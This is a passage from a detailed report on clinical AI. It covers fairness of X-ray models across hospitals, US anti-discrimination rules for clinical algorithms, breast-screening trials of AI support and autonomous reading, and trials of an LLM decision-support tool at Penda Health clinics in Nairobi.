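Retraining can remove group signals from the model. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and training penalizes the model when the prediction is correct. Another method gives more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. An ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-percentage-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Both methods could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

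Yang and colleagues note that some demographic variables directly cause disease, as sex does for breast cancer. Removing group signals can therefore discard useful information, so they suggest matching a model's reliance on such a variable to its true causal effect.

The other safeguards depend on auditing models by subgroup, though an audit doesn't itself correct anything. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, several checklists exist, but there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely assessing whether models in use are biased. The paper also cites evidence that models for predicting deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks did worse for people of lower socioeconomic status, which a hospital would miss if it audited only by race and sex.

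### Whether fairness survives a move to a new hospital

Most tests of these corrections use patients from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering every combination of four tasks, four ways of dividing the patients, six training methods and several settings. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

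The most accurate models in Boston were generally also the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the positive correlation was only weak. For fluid around the lungs, fairness between age groups carried over almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), while for a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50.

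A model trained in California to recognize X-rays with no finding wrongly cleared sick men and sick women there at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. An audit in California could not have measured this unequal effect of the distribution shift.

A hospital choosing a model usually has only the developer's figures, so the researchers compared ways of choosing from those figures alone. Picking the models that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps at other sites, on average, than picking those with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Adversarial training did best among the six methods. These results fit the shortcut explanation, since a link between age and disease that holds in Boston may not hold in Hanoi.

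The study tested many models, but its evidence on race is limited because only the Boston and California collections recorded race, which left one outside test site for that comparison. The models were built for research, and hospitals do not use them. Still, the study is a strong reason to test a model locally before accepting its developer's claim that it is fair. Yang and colleagues add that the FDA did not require external validation of clinical AI, and they want regulators to monitor whether fairness declines once a model is in use.

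### The objection that equal error rates make care worse

Equalizing error rates can be harmful. If a model finds 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another, the easiest way to make them equal is to do worse in the first group. The model would then miss ten more of every 100 sick people in that group, without helping anyone in the second. Researchers call this levelling down, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing equal error rates often leads to it. Their fairer models also scored worse on some other measures, including average precision, which summarizes how many of a model's positive results are correct as the threshold changes.

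The usual reply is that the loss of accuracy is often small. Yang and colleagues plotted the gap between groups against AUROC and found that accepting a slightly less accurate model could greatly reduce the gap. A developer can also set a minimum accuracy and then choose the fairest model that reaches it, which rules out the worst cases of levelling down. The cost-based score is a further counterexample, because predicting health instead of cost made the programme fairer by making it better at finding sick people.

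The objection is right about equality as a goal in itself, but it does not justify ignoring the gap. A more sensible aim is to raise accuracy in the worst-served group, and to accept a loss in other groups only if the worst-served group gains from it. By that standard, a ten-point gap should be investigated, and sometimes the right decision will be to leave it in place while someone collects better data.

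### The law in the United States

The most specific federal rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) applies the ban to the tools, including software, that hospitals and other covered organizations use to support clinical decisions. These organizations must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

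McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that these duties took effect on May 1, 2025. Whether an organization acted reasonably depends on its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. The organization is responsible for its own use of a tool, regardless of the developer's liability. The definition covers tools that assess health or determine eligibility for care, but not those for scheduling or staffing. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many tools used in health care fall outside this definition.

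The duty to search for risky tools applies to those with inputs that measure a protected trait, so it could miss both kinds of tool described above. The cost-based score did not use race, and an X-ray model receives only an image. A hospital could check both tools, find no race variable and take no further action. The general ban would still apply to both, but enforcing it would probably require someone to discover the harm first.

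The rule has survived a court challenge to other parts of the same regulation. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions on gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions, which do not include the section on clinical tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination. It is unclear how actively HHS will enforce the rule on algorithms. The American College of Radiology said in 2025 that the department's intentions had become less clear after it reorganized and took down several online compliance resources.

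Another civil rights law now offers much weaker protection against unintentional bias. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, HHS regulations also applied it to disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another, even unintentionally. In July 2026 HHS removed those provisions, following a similar change by the Department of Justice (2025). HHS will still treat statistical disparities as evidence when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

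LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that a 2001 Supreme Court decision already barred individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so people with such claims now have effectively no remedy under that law. The department argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and pushed hospitals to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic. The National Health Law Program counters in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that these provisions let communities challenge unequal access and harmful delays without proving intent.

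For clinical AI, the critics have the stronger argument, because bias in a model is rarely intentional. As far as anyone knows, the developers of the cost-based score did not intend to disadvantage Black patients. The change applies only to Title VI, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from that law, so hospitals may well argue that Section 1557 now also covers only intentional discrimination. The new policy also makes some corrections riskier. A hospital that set a separate threshold for Black patients to correct an unintended bias would be deliberately treating people differently by race, and could face a complaint of intentional discrimination. Changing what the model predicts or improving its data avoids that problem.

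State law will not fill much of the gap. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, and covers health care decisions, but Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) describes key exceptions for medical devices under FDA oversight and for organizations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include most hospitals and health insurers. California's rules on automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects them not to cover many systems because the underlying privacy law is limited in scope.

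## Breast screening: from second reader to reading alone

Screening programmes already use software that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and researchers have tested it on hundreds of thousands of women. In the largest tests, at least one radiologist still looked at every scan. Some researchers propose letting software clear the least suspicious scans without anyone looking at them, but there is much less evidence for this.

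### Double reading and interval cancers

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram in most organized European programmes. If they disagree, or both suspect cancer, a consensus meeting usually settles the case. The programme then clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which adding a second reader detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is a small gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

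A programme does not re-examine the women it clears, so it learns of a missed cancer only when the woman notices a lump or comes back for her next mammogram. Cancers found between screening rounds, after a mammogram that led to no diagnosis, are called interval cancers. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

The rate of interval cancers is a better test of AI than the number of cancers it finds. Software could raise that number by picking up slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, while missing dangerous ones. If it did, the rate of interval cancers would go up.

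The interval cancer rate is a limited measure of screening accuracy, because many interval cancers don't result from a reading mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial below, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Measuring mortality directly would take many more years.

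### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) ran within Sweden's national programme, at four sites in the southwest. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading aided by Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

The Transpara software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score. Scans scored 1 to 9 each went to one radiologist, and scans scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists consulted after first looking at the scan without the marks. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, as it did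 for 0.8% of women in the first report, the scan got standard double reading.

The software therefore worked at two levels of the A0 to A4 scale. Its opinion on whether a woman had cancer was advice (A1). When it cancelled the second reading, it took a bounded delegated action (A3), because nobody approved the cancellation for that woman.

Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,020 women in 2023, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, gave the final result for nearly all participants:

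| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,020 women** | | |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **Whole trial** | | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workload fell by 44%. Over the whole trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

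The trial mainly tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the largest increase the researchers would accept in exchange for the saved work. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, though the upper end of the interval is close to the limit. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that it was too small to do so. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds with AI, such as invasive ones (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

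Showing radiologists the score before they decide risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment should have overruled it. Lång and colleagues did so deliberately, expecting a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a real cancer. False positives did not increase, but the team warned that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software.

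The trial used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. It recorded no data on race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the software performs differently across these groups, as other image models do. The benefit may also depend on the double-reading system. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each scan. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that a Johns Hopkins team there found no significant change in detection or recall when radiologists used an AI tool.

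### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger and closer to everyday practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software came from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

Both radiologists still read every scan. The software labelled 57% of scans "normal" in the worklist. It classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but didn't show this before the radiologist had made a decision. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, a "safety net" alert then showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Delaying the alert limits automation bias, because the radiologist has already looked at the scan unaided.

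Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. Some of them might have been found anyway, since the other radiologist could have flagged the same scan. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

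The adjustment is important because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer. Some opened it for the scans labelled normal, then went back to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to scans that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI, given who was reading and the scan's label.

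Before weighting, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the weighting being right. PRAIM tested its method by estimating the effect of a placebo, which should be zero. The estimate was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. That interval is wide enough to allow a fair amount of bias, though probably not enough to explain the whole increase in detection. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so for now MASAI's result is stronger evidence.

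### Clearing scans with nobody looking

Both studies changed how radiologists looked at scans, and MASAI also changed how many radiologists looked at each one. Letting AI clear scans on its own would be a different intervention, because no radiologist would look at most scans.

The newest prospective evidence comes from AITIC, a study in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026. It compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI system Transpara classified scans with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the second strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, increased cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and increased the recall rate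 from 4.8% to 5.5%.

This is promising, but no woman's result depended on the software alone, because radiologists also read every scan under the standard strategy. ScreenPoint also reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. By those counts, the AI strategy found 43 more cancers, but the detection rates imply about 31 more, so the two sets of figures can't both be a simple comparison of the same cancers.

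AITIC also made two changes at once by having AI support radiologists on some scans and clear the others without a radiologist. Any extra cancers came from the scans that radiologists read with AI support. Clearing the other scans unread can save work and avoid false alarms, but it cannot find cancers. A programme could keep the extra detection and still have one radiologist read the low-risk scans, as MASAI did. The useful comparison for low-risk scans is therefore between one radiologist reading them and none.

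Published score distributions give an estimate of what the last reader contributes. In the first MASAI report, 30,464 of the 39,996 women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. If nobody had read those scans, screening would have missed 6 ÷ 39,996, or 1.5 cancers per 10,000 women screened. The same sum works for PRAIM's "normal" label and for the US study *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, using its figures for women without earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips:

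| | Scans cleared | Cancers radiologists found per 10,000 cleared scans | Extra missed cancers per 10,000 women screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, labelled normal | 57% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| MASAI, scores 1 to 7 | 76% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| US study, low risk | 64% | 6 | 3.8 |

These numbers are small and have wide margins of error. The US estimate could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. If all the MASAI cancers had later appeared as interval cancers, the rate in the AI group would have risen from 15.5 to about 17 per 10,000, still slightly below the 17.6 with standard double reading.

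Keeping the last human reader also takes a lot of radiologists' time. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, which is about 100 hours of work at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. For scans with scores of 8 and 9, they read 212 per cancer found, which is about four hours.

But the table probably understates the misses, because it counts only cancers that somebody found, and people look less carefully at scans they expect to be normal. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans labelled normal and 30 seconds for scans with no label or alert. Radiologists using the AI viewer found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans labelled normal, compared with 2.3 in the control group. The gap could be due to chance or to the radiologists' choice of viewer. But the label may also have made them less careful, and if so, the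 human check is already less reliable than it appears.

Removing the normal scans may change how radiologists read the others. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites evidence that radiologists flag more images when disease is more common among the scans they read, which could increase recalls. It calls for prospective tests before anyone clears scans this way. Radiologists who rarely see a normal breast may also lose skill over time.

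ScreenPoint itself states that autonomous use of Transpara has no FDA clearance and falls outside its European certificate. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026, in *ESR Essentials*) still treat AI as an optional aid that radiologists may always overrule. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers studies up to 2025, concludes that the evidence for replacing the radiologist "has not been produced". AITIC has since added some evidence, but a trial that randomly assigned low-score scans to one reader or none would answer much more of the question.

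### When the software cannot read the scan

A programme that cut most of its radiologists would also need a plan for days when the software doesn't work. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a Scottish study of 17,421 women attending screening, an old coding error kept 29% of the eligible scans from reaching the AI. The system's own rules then excluded 10% of the scans that did reach it. The programme still had its radiologists, so they could read all of these scans as usual.

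An AI's settings may not transfer to new scans either. When Google's mammography AI ran on live cases at 12 National Health Service sites in the UK, the scans differed enough from earlier data that the team had to reset the AI's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI did not affect anyone's care at the time. If it had been clearing scans alone, a wrong threshold could have led it to clear women who had cancer, or to send too many scans to the remaining radiologists.

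### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Autonomous clearing is already legal in Europe for chest X-rays. In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first fully autonomous imaging AI with a CE mark, the certificate a product needs for sale in the European Union. According to MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022), ChestLink issues the final report itself when it is highly certain that an X-ray shows no abnormality. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Oxipit expected ChestLink to handle 15% to 40% of the workload.

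Oxipit puts its sensitivity at 99.9%. Presumably this means it wrongly clears one abnormal X-ray in 1,000. If 5% of the people at a check-up clinic have an abnormal X-ray, that would be one error in every 20,000 people. In a hospital where half the X-rays are abnormal, it would be one in 2,000. The figure is the company's own, and it is an average over every kind of abnormality, so sensitivity could be much lower for one that matters, such as a small lung tumour. A convincing test would follow the cleared patients for years, as MASAI did.

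ChestLink was used early on in a setting where most people are healthy. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, adopted it for routine check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. According to an Oxipit case study, the software reports up to 80% of healthy X-rays at one clinic. Hospitals elsewhere have been more cautious. Norway's first project, at the Vestre Viken health trust, began as a pilot in 2025, and another medical centre chose a package whose reporting Oxipit calls "semi-autonomous". Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) in England introduced a competitor's chest X-ray software in August for decision support only.

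Sectra, whose image archive MASAI used, has bought Oxipit (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*). That could make ChestLink available to many more hospitals. Certification alone has not yet made autonomous reporting common.

### Rare disease and slow feedback

Mistakes in breast screening are rare and can take two years to appear, whereas an insulin pump's mistakes show up within minutes. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15.5 to 17 interval cancers per 10,000 women, a trial would need more than a million women in each group, compared with about 53,000 in MASAI.

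Routine audits have the same difficulty. Suppose a programme's software clears 100,000 scans a year and radiologists reread a random tenth of them. At the MASAI rate, those 10,000 scans would contain about two cancers that a radiologist would spot. If the software missed twice as many, there would be about four, and the programme couldn't tell that increase from chance.

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and the software had changed by the time the trial published its final result, more than three years after the last woman joined. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists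 had not found at screening.

Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can test new versions of the AI software on them. This is a cheap and sensible check, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. The woman may have surgery or radiotherapy she didn't need, and no one can identify her afterwards because her case looks like a successful treatment. The main concern is carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do.

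AI support found more in situ cancers. In the first MASAI report, there were 60 with AI and 38 without, a difference that accounts for about half of the extra cancers. In PRAIM, in situ cancers of the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI support, while the increase in invasive cancers was too small to rule out chance. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts, however, see a sign of real benefit in the full MASAI trial, where most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

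Interval cancers are a partial check, since finding dangerous tumours earlier should leave fewer to appear between screenings. In MASAI, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even if that fall is real, only one interval cancer was avoided for about every seven extra cancers found. The other six might have been found at the next screening round, when treatment could be harder, or might never have been found. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team plans to study the next round, which should help to distinguish between these possibilities.

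This also affects how to interpret MASAI's rise in sensitivity. The trial's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 and the interval rate unchanged at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%. More than half of the reported gain could therefore occur without preventing any interval cancers.

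Overdiagnosis is a reason to be cautious about AI that finds more cancers, but a much weaker reason to oppose AI that clears scans. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled PRAIM with all the "normal" scans left unread, recalls were 15% lower than with standard reading and detection was still 16.7% higher.

### What women have agreed to

Few women refuse AI in screening when they have the choice. In MASAI's first phase, 127 of 80,160 women (0.2%) opted out, as did 0.5% in the Scottish study. But the women who stayed in would still have a radiologist look at their scans, and some may not have read the information, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they would agree to have their scans read only by AI. A programme could ask women directly, and offer a human reading to anyone who wants one. If only a few percent asked for it, most of the saving would remain.

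Radiologists also act on information that is not in the image. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that let software clear those scans alone would need another way to make sure that women with symptoms were examined.

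## A language model that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi

Since 2024, Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has used a large language model to check its clinicians' work. Breast-screening software looks for one disease in one kind of image, but this model has to handle the many conditions seen in primary care, such as malaria, rashes and high blood pressure.

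Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the record during the visit and warns the clinical officer about possible mistakes. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

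### Why it interrupts only for serious problems

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the system sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also sends a summary of Kenyan guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and some sample answers. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

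Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to change the plan. The clinician makes every decision, so AI Consult is A1, advisory decision support.

The first version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and often didn't act on correct advice. Automatically checking every visit covers those where clinicians wouldn't have asked for advice, but it risks alert fatigue, which also undermined the sepsis alarms. Penda therefore lets only red alerts interrupt, and sets the threshold by rewriting the model's instructions. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but gaps in the patient's history mostly don't, because early tests produced too many alerts asking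 for more detail than Penda's clinicians normally record.

Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The green tick is useful too, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

### The 2025 study

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. OpenAI funded it, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who judged the results.

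Those 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval, 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the raters still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

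The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between two physicians judging the same treatment was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement is more likely to obscure a real difference than to create a false one. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Some of the apparent improvement in care may be a fuller description of the same care.

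The colours did correspond to the raters' judgments, but a green signal was far from a guarantee:

| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The tool had little effect until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, they had some training but no follow-up, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. The software ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved.

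Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it. Because the coaching was for clinicians who had the tool, the study measured the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

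In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Their answers may also be a poor measure of care. Patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%, compared with 12% of those given only appropriate medicines), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

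Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. One patient died in each group. The tool had raised red alerts for both patients, but in one case the clinician had no access to them, and in the other it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### The randomized trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a trial designed to test whether AI Consult benefits patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem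 such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. The evidence of benefit is still weak, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance.

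In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, a large effect to expect from advice when 98% of patients avoid failure anyway. They estimate that detecting a modest change in hospitalizations and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

The notes improved again, with about 1.7 times the odds that reviewers would rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate. But the trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever, which it compared in only 315 patients, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. These measures depend less on how well a clinician writes.

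Clinicians may also have followed too little of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

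An audit of 1,469 records from 2024, before Penda introduced the current version, found more harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), 67 of which ended up in the final notes. By comparison, the tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 records. Penda's own review of 99 responses from the first version had found none that were harmful. At a rate of 7.8%, about eight would have been harmful, so the two reviews probably used different standards.

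### What examinations and notes leave out

Language models do very well on medical examinations and written cases. The 2026 comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cautions that most comparisons with doctors use simulated or tidied-up cases, so they do not establish that a model is safe or effective in real care.

An examination question includes the facts needed to answer it, but in a clinic someone has to ask about the chest pain or listen to the infant's heart, and the model cannot use what nobody wrote down. Early on, Penda also had to stop the model from suggesting tests that its clinics didn't offer, and clinicians asked for advice that better reflected Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. Real notes are also full of abbreviations. The 2024 audit found invented content in 3.4% of records, mostly because the model had expanded an acronym wrongly or confused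 a drug name.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the notes leave out. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient independently, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

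After getting the feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only about one percentage point lower after the feedback, a difference that could be due to chance.

Academic physicians who reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood its long-term risks better, or the doctors on site may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. Either way, the study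 is a reason to discount the improvement that reviewers saw in Nairobi, where nobody re-examined the patients.

Only 2.6% of the Kano patients had malaria, but health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for it. The model's feedback reduced this to 50%, still twice the doctors' rate. The feedback also led health workers to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but these did not find significantly more cases. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that matched the doctor's plan, so they could not be relied on to filter out bad advice.

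### Measuring harm and omissions

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure the harm that a model's advice could do if a clinician followed it exactly. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

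The main score counts a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one and a moderate error 8 times as much. Suppose a case calls for one action that is severely harmful to omit, two that are moderately harmful to omit and four that are mildly harmful to omit. An answer that omits only the first action includes the other six but gets 20 of 44 points for completeness (45%). If it omitted only one of the last four instead, it would get 98%.

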